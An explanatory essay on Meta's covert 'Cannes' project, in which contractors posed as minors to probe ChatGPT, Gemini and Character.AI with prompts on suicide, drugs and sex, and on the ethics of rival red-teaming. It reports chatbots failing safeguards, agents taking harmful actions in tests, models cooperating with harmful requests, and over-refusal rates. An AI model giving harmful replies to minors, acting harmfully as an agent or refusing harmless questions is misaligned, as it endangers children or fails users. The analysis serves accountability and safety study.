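# Testing rival companies' chatbots with child personas: ethics, law and disclosure

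## How Meta's contractors tested rival chatbots as pretend teenagers

AI chatbots are programs that answer typed messages in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known, and Google, Meta and many smaller firms run similar services. Many teenagers and younger children use them for homework and for advice on personal problems, so the companies build in safeguards, such as training, filters and age-based settings, meant to stop the chatbots from giving harmful answers. An outsider can test whether these safeguards protect children by opening an account as a pretend child and seeing how the chatbot responds.

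WIRED reported on 30 June 2026 that Meta had paid for tests of this kind on its competitors' chatbots. According to The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*, which retells WIRED's findings, hundreds of contractors posed as teenagers and sent messages about suicide, drugs and sex to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Character.AI, a service on which users talk with invented characters. Meta called the project Cannes internally, and none of the three companies knew about it. Meta defends it as routine safety work. The three companies say they never approved it, and Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told WIRED that safety can become a cover for anticompetitive practices. The dispute is about whether one AI developer may secretly test another's product, and how outsiders could tell safety research from commercial intelligence-gathering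 when the two may look the same.

WIRED's report drew on internal documents and interviews with five people familiar with the project, according to Mint, which gives the fullest retelling. The former contractors asked for anonymity because they did not have permission to speak publicly. WIRED saw spreadsheets of prompts and account details, and Meta's spokesperson justified the work and did not dispute it, so the main facts do not depend on the contractors' memory.

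### From dummy account to spreadsheet

Covalen, an outsourcing company that works for Meta, ran Cannes day to day. The Irish Times' *Meta contractor Covalen plans to make 700 workers redundant at Dublin operation* (2026) describes it as a subsidiary of CPL, with about 2,000 people at Sandyford in Dublin who moderate content and do other work for Meta. Some of its staff help to train AI models. The Los Angeles Times' *AI job disruption has come for Ireland's technology sector* (2026) features a former translator who joined a data annotation team there in 2024. Annotators label or write the examples from which a model learns. A woman who did this for Meta through Covalen for 14 months spoke anonymously in the Irish Examiner's *AI bots trained to replace humans won't keep children safe online* (2026). She wrote prompts and responses to teach the models about subjects that included suicide, self-harm,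 eating disorders and sex. The article does not connect her with Cannes, but Covalen clearly had people whose ordinary work resembled it.

A Cannes worker began by opening a dummy account with one of the three chatbots, registered under invented details that included a birth date making the user younger than 18. One spreadsheet that WIRED reviewed listed the profiles' names, passwords and birth dates. The accounts used Gmail and Outlook addresses, according to ThePrint's *Meta asked workers to pose as minors* (2026).

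The birth date matters because AI companies offer their models in two ways. The consumer product is the app or website that the public uses, where each account has an age on file and whatever protections the company has added for young users. The API lets programmers send text to the model from their own software, and it may lack the consumer product's filters and age settings. Testing through an API is faster, since a short script can send thousands of messages. But a tester who wants to see what a 15-year-old would see has to use the consumer product, as the Cannes workers did. Much of that work was manual, which probably helps explain why the project needed hundreds of people.

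Next the worker sent the chatbot a message, called a prompt. The prompts seem to have been written in advance, since one former contractor spoke to WIRED of the text "they were asking us to test". Many were in the voice of a child or teenager in some kind of crisis. A child persona is a pretend user under 18, played by an adult tester or, in some other studies, by a language model. Mint's examples include a pregnancy at 13 after contact with an adult neighbor, an eating disorder kept from parents, and a fifth-grader's account of a classmate with a gun. American fifth-graders are usually ten or eleven, and the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, so some of the children in the prompts were too young to have an account. It is unclear whether the workers matched the birth date on the account to the age in the message.

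Other prompts tested profanity and racial slurs, or described violent fantasies. Some weren't in English, including one in French about a real teenager's suicide after bullying. Workers also sent images, including pictures of pills, knives and nooses, and a medical illustration of a gynecological procedure.

Finally, the worker copied the chatbot's reply into a spreadsheet, according to The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI*. Ticong (2026) points out in *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* that a large enough collection of replies could show when a system refuses, when it directs a young user to help and when its safeguards appear to break.

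The Cannes project had features of two established methods for testing AI systems, red teaming and benchmarking. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses. Benchmarking means giving several systems the same set of prompts and comparing their scores. A red team can change its approach after every reply and learns something from a single successful attack, while a benchmark needs a fixed list of prompts and consistent scoring for the comparison to be useful. WIRED found that many of the Cannes prompts were aimed at getting answers the safeguards should have blocked, which is the purpose of red teaming. But an internal Covalen document described the project as "comprehensive AI safety benchmarking" and said it produced data for "model comparison and compliance". The quoted phrases don't specify which rules "compliance" referred to.

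Either method can be used with the operator's agreement, but Cannes was covert testing, which means testing a system without its operator's consent or knowledge. Anyone who opens a chatbot account accepts the terms of service, a contract that includes the usage policy. All three companies' terms appear to forbid at least some of what the workers did, although Google told WIRED that it had too little information to decide whether anyone had broken its terms.

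### Dates and numbers

According to the retellings, the workers finished a round of more than 45,000 prompts in August 2025, and the project was still active on 21 April 2026. Cannes therefore ran for at least eight months. Nobody has published a starting date, and 21 April is only the last day on which WIRED could show activity.

Six days later, on 27 April, Covalen proposed to make 700 people redundant in Dublin, after cutting more than 300 jobs earlier in the year. The Communications Workers Union, which represents several hundred of the staff, blamed Meta's spending on AI. The Irish Times does not link the cuts to Cannes, and saying that they ended it would be a guess.

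Besides the August total, WIRED had a spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts. Hundreds dealt with suicide and self-harm, and hundreds more with eating disorders. At least 239, about 6 percent, involved sex or romance, and the sexual ones raise the hardest legal questions.

Adding the two figures together could count some prompts twice, because the 3,748 may belong to the August round. It is also unclear whether the 45,000 figure refers to different prompts or to every time a prompt was sent. If it includes every sending, and the workers put each prompt to all three chatbots, there were about 15,000 different prompts. If it refers to different prompts, the chatbots could have given far more than 45,000 replies. IBTimes UK's *Meta Secretly Paid Workers to Pose as Teenagers to Target Rival AI* puts the number of prompts in the single spreadsheet at "nearly 38,000", which is ten times too many and looks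 like a misreading of 3,748.

One of the three targets, Character.AI, shut off open-ended chat for users under 18 in late 2025, while the testing was under way. A dummy account with a teenager's birth date would then no longer have had access to this feature, which the service was known for. It is not publicly known how Covalen's workers dealt with the change, or whether they dropped Character.AI from the later rounds.

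### Why children's use of chatbots was already a public concern

By the time of WIRED's report, Pew Research Center (2025) had surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 and found that 64 percent used chatbots. About three in ten of all those surveyed used them every day. ChatGPT had been used by 59 percent, Gemini by 23 percent, Meta AI by 20 percent and Character.AI by 9 percent, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*. Cannes thus covered the two most popular products in Pew's list. Most of what teenagers did with chatbots was harmless enough. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 57 percent had searched for information and 54 percent had got help with schoolwork. But Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's online safety, had found that more than 70 percent of American teens turned to AI for companionship, a result cited in PBS's *Study says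 ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. Age limits did little to keep younger children out. In a British survey by Internet Matters, cited by The Decoder, 58 percent of those aged 9 to 12 said they used chatbots despite a minimum age of 13. There had also been deaths. A 14-year-old user of Character.AI died by suicide after months of intense attachment to a chatbot, and the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had played a role in their son's suicidal thoughts.

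Meta was under pressure over its own chatbots at the same time. On 15 August 2025 the US senator Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to demand documents about reports that the company's chatbots held romantic and "sensual" exchanges with children. *Kids Deserve Protection* (2025), an announcement from Hawley's office, said a Senate subcommittee would investigate. An internal Meta document had allowed such conversations, and the company later closed its AI characters to teenagers. In September the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, began an inquiry into AI and child safety that covered Meta, OpenAI and Google, among others.

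The Cannes round of 45,000 prompts ended in August, the month of Hawley's letter, but a round of that size had very likely begun before the letter arrived on the 15th. The dates are therefore weak evidence that Cannes was Meta's response to these events. The Decoder plausibly suggests that the broader worry about teenagers and chatbots drove the testing, but this is the outlet's inference. The phrases published from Covalen's document describe what the project delivered and do not explain why Meta ordered it.

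### What is still unknown

The biggest unknown is what Meta did with the replies. The documents that WIRED reviewed did not show how, or whether, Meta used them. Meta's spokesperson said that the company does not use competitor benchmarking to train its own AI models. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. At least one former contractor worried that Cannes was a way of taking material from rivals for Meta's benefit, but no published evidence supports that suspicion. The spokesperson's denial covers only training, so Meta could still use the spreadsheets to compare its products with ChatGPT, rewrite its own rules for answering minors or check that it met some outside requirement. Ticong also distinguishes training on a rival's answers from studying them, and notes that each would raise different concerns.

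How often each chatbot failed is also unknown, although the project was described as benchmarking, which normally produces scores. WIRED noted that a chatbot refused one request, from a supposed high school student who wanted to know where to get cocaine. Google looked at the sample prompts that WIRED sent it and said its review suggested that Gemini had responded in line with its safety policies, but Google was judging its own product on a selection of the material. The few results made public are not enough to rank the three chatbots or to say even roughly whether their safeguards mostly worked.

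The retellings also don't mention whether anyone ran the same prompts through Meta's own assistant. The words "model comparison" make this likely, since otherwise the spreadsheets would have contained no direct information about Meta's own product. The retellings also omit the total number of rounds, prompts and dummy accounts, and what happened when a reply was plainly dangerous. The three companies learned of the project only through WIRED, so if the workers did record serious failures, Meta did not tell the engineers who could have fixed them.

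### After the report

In the companies' first responses, OpenAI said it was "looking into the issue" and would not comment further. Google said it had not authorized the testing and did not know its purpose, and Character.AI called the reported conduct a violation of its terms of service. Covalen did not reply to WIRED.

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that OpenAI, Google or Character.AI had sued Meta or Covalen, announced a ban on the accounts or published the results of an internal review. There was also no public sign that a regulator or legislator in the United States or Europe had opened proceedings about Cannes. The companies may have responded privately, for example by closing accounts or sending a lawyer's letter.

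New surveys found that chatbot use began well before the official minimum age. Common Sense Media surveyed 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17 and reported on 27 October that nearly half of those aged 9 to 12 had used an AI chatbot or companion. Among nine-year-olds it was more than a third, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). KJZZ's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a separate survey of 5,500 students by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. The survey found that young people who turned to AI when in distress, the group the Cannes personas imitated, were more likely to report poor mental health and a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts. The foundation's head of research warned that the data cannot settle whether chatbots make things worse or whether already struggling students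 seek them out.

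## The case that testing rivals without asking is ordinary safety work

In a brief public defense of Cannes, a Meta spokesperson called testing and benchmarking chatbot responses a "responsible, industry-standard practice" and denied training Meta's models on the results, The Next Web reports. The statement doesn't explain why Meta needed its rivals' answers or why the workers had to pose as teenagers. But Meta's safety reports, evidence from a trial in New Mexico and the conduct of other AI companies support a fuller and stronger defense.

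### Why a company would want a rival's score

By the summer of 2025 Meta knew that one of its own chatbots did badly on several of the subjects Cannes covered. The chatbot broke Meta's own content rules in 66.8 percent of red-team tests on child sexual exploitation, 63.6 percent of those on sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate, and 54.8 percent of those on suicide and self-harm, according to Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026). The results were in an internal report dated 6 June 2025, which came out at the trial of New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta over the safety of children on its services.

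These percentages come from red teaming, so a failure rate of two in three doesn't mean that a child in an ordinary conversation would get a harmful reply two times in three. NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, an announcement about a professor who served as an expert witness in the case, gives the top figure as how often Meta's chatbots broke the rules, but Axios specifies that the product was unreleased. The tests are therefore evidence about a chatbot in development and provide little evidence about the ones children were using.

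A failure rate of 54.8 percent could come from weak safeguards, unusually hard prompts or strict grading, and Meta could not tell which from its own score. Suppose it had sent the same prompts to ChatGPT and graded the replies by the same rules, with either of two invented results. If ChatGPT had failed half the time, the prompts were probably hard enough to defeat everyone's safeguards, and Meta would have needed to invent better ones. If ChatGPT had failed 5 percent of the time, methods that worked already existed and Meta was behind. The August round of Cannes ended about two months after the red-team report, so Meta had an obvious reason to want such a comparison that summer, although nobody has shown that the report led to the project.

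Meta did not need a rival's score to see that a product failing more than half of its tests on suicide needed work. Rivals' scores are more useful for deciding how low the failure rate must fall before launch. Zero is a poor target on its own, because a chatbot can reach it by refusing to discuss suicide at all, and would then also turn away a teenager looking for help.

In another field, cybersecurity, Meta's 2026 model Muse Spark wrongly refused 11 percent of harmless questions, according to the company's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. The figure rose to 30.3 percent with the added protections of the Meta AI app in its default mode. If testing shows that a rival's chatbot rarely fails and still answers harmless questions, Meta knows it can aim for both.

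The same document shows how a comparison can help. One test has a model work as an agent, carrying out tasks on its own, and gives it the chance to take harmful actions. Muse Spark took them in 47.7 percent of cases. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly worse, at 51.4 percent, and if Meta had tested no other rival, it might have concluded that the problem was just difficult. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. Ten weeks later, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gave a rate of 1.1 percent for the updated model. Meta doesn't credit the comparison with the improvement, but its engineers could see in April that two other companies had avoided these failures.

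Meta also compares its protections for young users with its rivals', and disclosed this on 28 April 2026, two months before WIRED's story. For general content safety, it measures how often major commercial assistants break Meta's rules. For youth safety, it uses assistants that offer a dedicated experience for young people. Meta calibrates AI models against human judgments, then uses them to grade the replies, and it applies a statistical test to separate real differences from chance. It considers the rivals' results when setting the limits its own assistant must meet before release.

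Meta does not name Cannes or Covalen in the passage, or explain how it got access to its rivals' youth products. But the description closely matches the "model comparison and compliance" in Covalen's internal document, and it appeared a week after the last known activity on Cannes. It seems likely that Cannes supplied some of the data. If so, the passage also gives the most innocent available explanation of what Meta did with the spreadsheets.

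The denial about training is also consistent with this use. Meta keeps its content-safety test sets out of its models' training data. A model trained on the test questions can score well without being any safer, so a company that wants a working benchmark has a selfish reason to keep them separate. That practice covers the prompts, but Meta does not describe what happens to the rivals' replies.

Using rivals as a benchmark has two weaknesses. If every assistant fails often, a lax limit will look acceptable because it matches the competition. Companies also have different rules about what a chatbot may tell a teenager, so a rival can fail Meta's test while following its own policy. Meta acknowledges the second problem and says it does not treat these comparisons as a measure of how safe each company's users are. The scores are still useful for judging how hard a set of prompts is, but much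 less useful for deciding which company protects children best.

### Why the tests used consumer accounts

The case for comparing chatbots extends to using false birth dates only if the tests need to cover the consumer products, which can have protections that the APIs lack. Meta tested GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini through their APIs for its published scores, and it warns that the results leave out any extra protections in the web and mobile versions. Anthropic gave a similar warning about ChatGPT after it and OpenAI agreed to test each other's models in the summer of 2025.

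The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit Technical Brief* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude through both the API and the public chat window, and treated the difference in results as the safety that the consumer system adds. It could test Meta AI only as a consumer product, because Meta AI had no public API at the time. A competitor that wanted to compare its chatbot with Meta's would have had the same problem. Anyone who accepts Meta's defense therefore has to accept it from OpenAI or Google too, if those companies send contractors to test Meta AI under invented names.

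The alternatives to false birth dates had their own problems. Meta could have recruited real teenagers, but exposing them to whatever the chatbots wrote about suicide and sex would clearly have been worse than having adults do the testing. It could have asked the three companies for test accounts, but they might have refused a competitor or given the accounts special attention, which could have spoiled the test. A defender of Cannes can therefore argue that using adults with invented birth dates was the least harmful way for Meta to get an accurate measurement. This argument is reasonable, but it holds only if Meta had no workable way to cooperate with the companies, and there is no public evidence that it tried to.

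### What AI companies do with each other's models

The best evidence for the "industry-standard" part of Meta's statement comes from a dispute between two other companies. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to the API for its Claude models. LeadingAge Ohio's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* (2025), which reposts part of WIRED's story, dates the cut-off to a Tuesday, probably 29 July. The news came out on 1 August. Anthropic's spokesperson, Christopher Nulty, said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5 and called this "a direct violation of our terms of service". The tool was Claude Code, a programming assistant, according to Crouse's *Claude API Controversy* (2025). Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to reverse engineer its models or use them to develop competing products, according to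 The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*.

OpenAI connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing and safety. The safety prompts covered child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation, according to the extract from WIRED in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*. OpenAI used the results to see how its own models behaved under similar conditions and to adjust them where necessary. Hannah Wong, its chief communications officer, said that it was "industry standard to evaluate other AI systems to benchmark progress and improve safety". She respected Anthropic's decision to revoke its access but found it disappointing, since OpenAI's API remained open to Anthropic.

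Nulty then promised that OpenAI would keep API access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, "as is standard practice across the industry". This is stronger evidence than OpenAI's use of nearly the same phrase. OpenAI was defending itself, as Meta was a year later, so both had reason to call their conduct normal. Anthropic was the aggrieved party and had a motive to call all of OpenAI's testing improper, but it still accepted that rivals may test Claude for safety.

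The promise left unclear where evaluation ends and product development begins. OpenAI was building a competitor to Claude, and adjusting its models based on Claude's answers helped it do so. Meta is in the same position if its engineers change Meta AI after reading how ChatGPT answered a user posing as a 13-year-old.

Google also had contractors compare Gemini's answers with Claude's. They had up to 30 minutes per prompt to decide which answer was better on criteria such as truthfulness, according to The Decoder's *Google pits its Gemini AI against Anthropic's Claude in internal benchmarking tests*, which draws on documents that TechCrunch obtained in late 2024. Techzine reports that the contractors noticed references to Claude in the internal platform where Google showed them the answers, so they apparently didn't need accounts with Anthropic. Google confirmed the comparisons and, like Meta,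 denied using the rival's model to improve its own directly.

The other example is Bard, the Google chatbot later renamed Gemini. According to The Next Web, Business Insider reported in 2025 that contractors had compared Bard's answers with ChatGPT's and then rewritten Bard's to match or beat them. This goes well beyond checking for safety. Using a competitor's answers as a target comes close to distillation, even if nobody copied a sentence. The precedent is awkward for Meta because it shows that comparison is common, but also that a company may do it to catch up with a rival, which is what Meta's critics suspect.

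By 2026 developers were also publishing their rivals' safety results by name. Meta's April report compares how often models give in when another AI model attacks them over several messages and keeps changing its approach. The rates were 81.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 44.6 percent for Meta's own Muse Spark, 37.6 percent for GPT-5.4 and 31.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, so two competitors did better than Meta's model. Anthropic (2026) published a study of harmful behavior by AI agents that covered its own models and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

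### How far these examples support Cannes

The examples differ from Cannes in how the testers accessed the rival's model, who they claimed to be, and what they did with the results.

| Comparison | Access to the rival's model | False identities | Minors' accounts | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannes | Consumer products | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's tests of Claude | API | None reported | None reported | No, internal use |
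| Google's comparison of Gemini with Claude | Answers shown in Google's own platform | None reported | None reported | No, internal use |
| Google's comparison of Bard with ChatGPT | Not reported | None reported | None reported | No, internal use |
| Meta's scores for rival models in 2026 | API | None reported | None reported | Yes, by name |
| Meta's youth benchmarks in 2026 | Youth versions of rivals' assistants | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Method only |
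| Anthropic's study of AI agents | Simulated tasks | None reported | None reported | Yes, by name |

This answers the complaint that Meta should not have tested its rivals at all. Sending another company's model prompts about self-harm or child abuse is an established practice, and companies do not always publish what they find.

The disguise has no such support. OpenAI was a known customer when it tested Claude, so Anthropic could object to part of the testing and cut off its access. OpenAI, Google and Character.AI couldn't do the same with Cannes, because the dummy accounts looked like they belonged to teenagers. Rumman Chowdhury, who reviewed a sample of the prompts for WIRED, objected that a long project run through accounts "masquerading as children" was outside what people usually mean by industry-standard evaluation.

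Meta's defenders can partly explain the lack of a precedent. Other companies may test their rivals on things other than protections for teenagers, in which case Meta was doing useful work that others neglected. Or they may test those protections as quietly as Meta did, in which case Cannes really was standard. No public evidence supports either possibility, and a practice that nobody else is known to follow is hard to call standard. The better defense of the dummy accounts is that Meta needed them to measure the protections, which would be true even if no other company used them.

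Meta also weakens its position by not publishing the results. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Advanced AI*, Meta promised that its reports would share what it found, how it tested its models and where its evaluations fell short. The April report describes the youth comparison but gives no figures, and the contents list of the July report has no section on young users. Meta can still use the results internally to make Meta AI safer, so withholding them doesn't prove that the safety purpose was a pretext. But parents and regulators learned nothing from the more than 45,000 prompts about whether the chatbots protect children.

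Meta could also have published its results without accusing a competitor by name. It had already publicized a comparison, by the online safety company Alice, of Instagram's accounts for teenagers with a "leading unnamed competitor's platform", according to PPC Land's *Meta's 13+ content shield goes global*. A similar table for chatbots, with Meta AI's failure rate next to those of three unnamed rivals, would let outsiders check whether Cannes produced the safety benchmark that Covalen described.

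## The case that rivals should not test each other in secret

Even if Meta had published its scores, OpenAI, Google and Character.AI would have had no say in whether Meta tested their chatbots using fake teenage personas. Critics of Cannes can accept that safety benchmarks are useful, but they object to a competitor running one in secret, on its own authority, and keeping the results private.

### What the tested companies said

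Only Character.AI accused Meta of breaking its terms of service, although some retellings suggest that all three companies did. Mint reports that its spokesperson said the testing violated both its terms and "the characters and worlds our community has created". The second complaint is about the service's users, since a worker who tried to push a character into talking about sex or suicide may have been using a character that another user had made.

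Google had not authorized the testing and could not say whether it broke the company's terms. It had seen WIRED's sample prompts but would presumably have needed to trace the accounts to investigate further. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said only that the company was looking into the issue. A year earlier, OpenAI had defended its own tests of Claude as industry standard, which would have made it awkward to condemn the testing outright, though nobody at the company has given that as a reason for its response.

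According to Mint, WIRED found that the testing appeared to conflict with the competitors' terms. The Next Web says outright that all three companies' terms bar it. Neither OpenAI nor Google has publicly claimed that the testing broke its terms.

### Chowdhury's criticism

Rumman Chowdhury reviewed a sample of the prompts and a summary of Meta's Cannes project for WIRED. She accepted part of Meta's defense, saying that a large set of prompts about young people's safety could help compare chatbots' safeguards. But she thought Cannes differed from publicly known safety benchmarks in its scale, its lack of transparency and Meta's failure to tell its rivals. She objected to the months of testing through accounts posing as children, and said the project appeared designed to break rules systematically. According to IBTimes UK, she also faulted Meta for withholding the data from the public. She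 concluded that Cannes belonged to a "governance gray zone where safety becomes a convenient cover for anticompetitive practices".

This conduct falls in a gray zone because no clear rule covers it and nobody outside the company is responsible for checking it. The workers would have filled in the same spreadsheets whether Meta wanted to protect teenagers or to catch up with ChatGPT. Chowdhury identified an opportunity for abuse, but she had no evidence of what Meta did with the replies, so her remark doesn't prove that Meta took it.

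Critics can fairly say that Meta may have benefited from its rivals' work on safeguards, and learned their weak points, without giving them anything in return. The published facts don't support the stronger claim that the testing was anticompetitive. Companies that study each other's products often compete harder as a result.

Chowdhury had helped to run tests on this scale with the companies' agreement. In August 2023 she helped to organize a public red-teaming event at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, according to CyberScoop. There, 2,244 people sent more than 165,000 messages to models from eight developers, including Meta, Google and OpenAI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. That is over three and a half times the number of prompts in the August round of Cannes, so Cannes cannot have been wrong because of its size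 alone.

The larger difference was that the organizers worked with the companies. The developers supplied the models, and the organizers planned to give them the data so that they could improve their systems, according to Mislove (2023), a White House science official, in *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* records that the companies and other partners received the final report for review before publication.

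Meta therefore knew from its own participation that competitors could agree to take the same test. But the participants worked with API models on a special platform, so the event could not have shown how ChatGPT responds when an account belongs to a 15-year-old. Consent was easier to arrange for that kind of test than it would have been for Cannes.

### Why permission matters

The term "red team" came to AI from security work, where it implies permission. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a red team as a group "authorized and organized" to imitate an attack on an organization. The group aims to improve that organization's security by showing what a successful attack could do and which defenses work.

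AI researchers use the term "red teaming" more loosely. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) applies it to outside testers who may or may not have explicit consent. Cannes was red teaming in this looser sense, so critics can't reject it just by saying it wasn't. They can, however, point to the protections that permission provides in security work. A bank that hires a red team can put certain systems off limits, knows whom to call if something breaks, and receives a list of its weaknesses at the end. If ChatGPT gave a dangerous answer to a supposed 13-year-old during Cannes, the people who found out worked for one of OpenAI's competitors.

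A company can get a rival's permission for a test without spoiling it. A bank's managers can authorize a red team without telling their own security staff when the attack will come. OpenAI's managers could agree to let Meta open some accounts with teenage birth dates during the coming year, without learning which accounts they were. This would largely answer Meta's worry that a rival with advance warning would give the test accounts special attention. OpenAI might still strengthen its safeguards for every teenager once it knew that tests were coming, but that would not be a bad outcome.

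Without permission, Meta has to rely on an exception for safety work. If testers decide for themselves when the exception applies, a company that only wants to copy its rival's answers can claim to be doing safety research, and so can someone who wants to get harmful material out of a chatbot. The operator sees much the same messages in each case and can't tell the motives apart.

American hacking policy deals with a similar problem. In 2022 the US Department of Justice directed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. It added that claiming to do research is "not a free pass" for people acting in bad faith, such as those who look for flaws in devices to extort the owners. *New DOJ CFAA Enforcement Policy Offers Solace*, a commentary from the law firm Foley & Lardner, still warned businesses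 that criminals might use the policy to disguise unlawful activity. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on AI companies, would also give testers legal protection only if they disclosed flaws responsibly and did not misuse sensitive information.

Longpre and colleagues found in early 2024 that Meta's protections for security researchers gave the company "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. If Meta doesn't let outsiders vouch for their own motives when they test its systems, it can hardly expect OpenAI to take its word about Cannes. Longpre and colleagues proposed judging researchers afterwards by their conduct, with independent review, so that neither side would have the final say. Nobody has reported such a review of Cannes.

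### If every developer did the same

One can also judge a practice by imagining that everyone adopts it. Suppose six AI developers each sent 45,000 prompts, the size of the August round, to each of the other five. Each company would send 225,000 prompts and receive as many. The total would be 1.35 million prompts per round, or 5.4 million a year if the companies repeated the tests every three months.

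If the Cannes figure is instead the total for all three chatbots, each chatbot received about 15,000 prompts. At that rate, six companies testing one another would send 450,000 prompts in total per round, and each company would receive 75,000.

Either number is small for services of this size. Longpre and colleagues noted that ChatGPT had more than 100 million weekly users by early 2024. Traffic would therefore not be the main problem, but a company trying to learn how often real teenagers come to it in a crisis would have many invented crises mixed in with the real ones.

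A more serious problem is that five competitors would know how each chatbot had failed, while the company able to fix it would not see their findings. The six companies would produce 30 sets of results, one for each pairing of tester and target. If they agreed to share these results, each company would get five outside assessments of its own product from the same prompts.

Companies would also defend themselves. *Testing the Black Box* (2026), an analysis of the obstacles to independent testing of health chatbots, reports that bot detection, device fingerprinting and message limits already hinder researchers. A developer that expected five competitors to open false accounts would have good reason to add more barriers or demand proof of age. These measures would also affect academics and real teenagers. The developer might also learn to recognize test accounts and give them safer answers than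 real children get, which would make the competitors' scores worthless.

Meta's defenders could reply that five hostile testers for every chatbot would be good for children, because competitors have the skill and the motive to find what a company's own staff miss. This is a fair argument for testing, but not for keeping the failures secret. Secret results would make the tester's own chatbot safer if its engineers used them well, but would do nothing for children using the chatbot that failed. The argument from universal adoption is therefore a strong one against hiding the results and a weaker one against testing without permission.

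### When a company refuses

A rule requiring permission lets the tested company refuse, and a company with dangerous flaws has the most reason to refuse. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) observes that developers already decide who gets access to their models and in what form. Researchers who probe the models risk losing that access.

Such a rule could have stopped a useful test of Meta's own product, because Meta would have had little reason to authorize it. Common Sense Media (2025) published a risk assessment of Meta AI on 28 August 2025, the same month as the Cannes round, and recommended that nobody under 18 use the assistant. It reported that Meta AI repeatedly gave testers using teen accounts advice that could cause serious injury or death.

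Critics of Cannes can avoid this result by applying the rule only to competitors. That would exempt Common Sense Media, which has no rival chatbot to improve and published its findings. The rule would also have to cover anyone a competitor pays, or a company could avoid the rule by hiring a contractor, as Meta hired Covalen.

Competitors could still test one another by agreement, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in June and early July 2025. Each company ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that both companies relaxed some of their filters to let the tests run, and that they exchanged results before publication to reduce the risk of major misunderstandings. Both companies published their reports on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) said the approach supports "accountable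 and transparent evaluation".

The agreement did not prevent criticism. Bowman and colleagues, who worked on Anthropic's side, found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with clearly harmful requests from simulated users, including some about terrorism and illegal drugs. They also reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models. The companies completed the exchange despite a commercial quarrel, publishing about four weeks after Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude.

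But Meta would not have learned what it wanted to know about teenagers from this exchange. The two companies involved tested models through APIs, not the consumer products, and the tests covered topics such as excessive flattery, self-preservation and help with misuse. An exchange also has to suit both sides. Meta, whose unreleased chatbot had just done badly in its own red-team tests, would have had to let competitors look for similar failures. Two companies that test each other may also be tempted to test less rigorously, since each holds the other's bad results.

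Independent evaluators have less reason to be lenient, and they can test the consumer products. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy took the categories of harm for its audit from a Canadian bill, so no competitor chose the standard. Published audits of this kind could give Meta much of the comparison it wanted without Meta creating false accounts of its own.

The evaluators often need the companies' cooperation too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which covers assessments from inside AI companies, expects an agreement between evaluator and developer to govern access in most cases. *Testing the Black Box* concludes that "no reliable permission pathway exists" for researchers who want to test consumer chatbots from outside.

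A court settlement offers one model for evaluating a company without letting it choose the evaluator alone. Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States* describes an agreement, approved on 26 August 2026, about the safety of young people on Facebook and Instagram. Meta and a committee of the states will jointly select an independent auditor, who will check whether Meta carries out the agreed changes and publish summaries of the findings. The 29 states had to sue to get this arrangement, and it doesn't give anyone a right to test chatbots.

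None of these arrangements settles what a developer should do if it suspects that a rival's chatbot is dangerous to children, the rival refuses a test and no independent evaluator has examined the product. Waiting could leave children at risk, but if the developer tested in secret, others would again have to take its word that its intentions were good. The developer could at least request the test in writing and publicize the refusal. Meta is not known to have asked its rivals, so it cannot cite a refusal to justify Cannes.

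## The case for testing without permission in the public interest

Many academic evaluators and watchdog groups think an outsider shouldn't need a company's permission to test a chatbot that the public already uses. Similarly, a consumer magazine that tests child car seats buys them in a shop without asking the manufacturer. In return for this freedom, the tester would have to work for the public's benefit and make the findings known. A company with a dangerous chatbot could then not block a test by refusing permission. The freedom would not extend to a competitor that meant to keep its results private.

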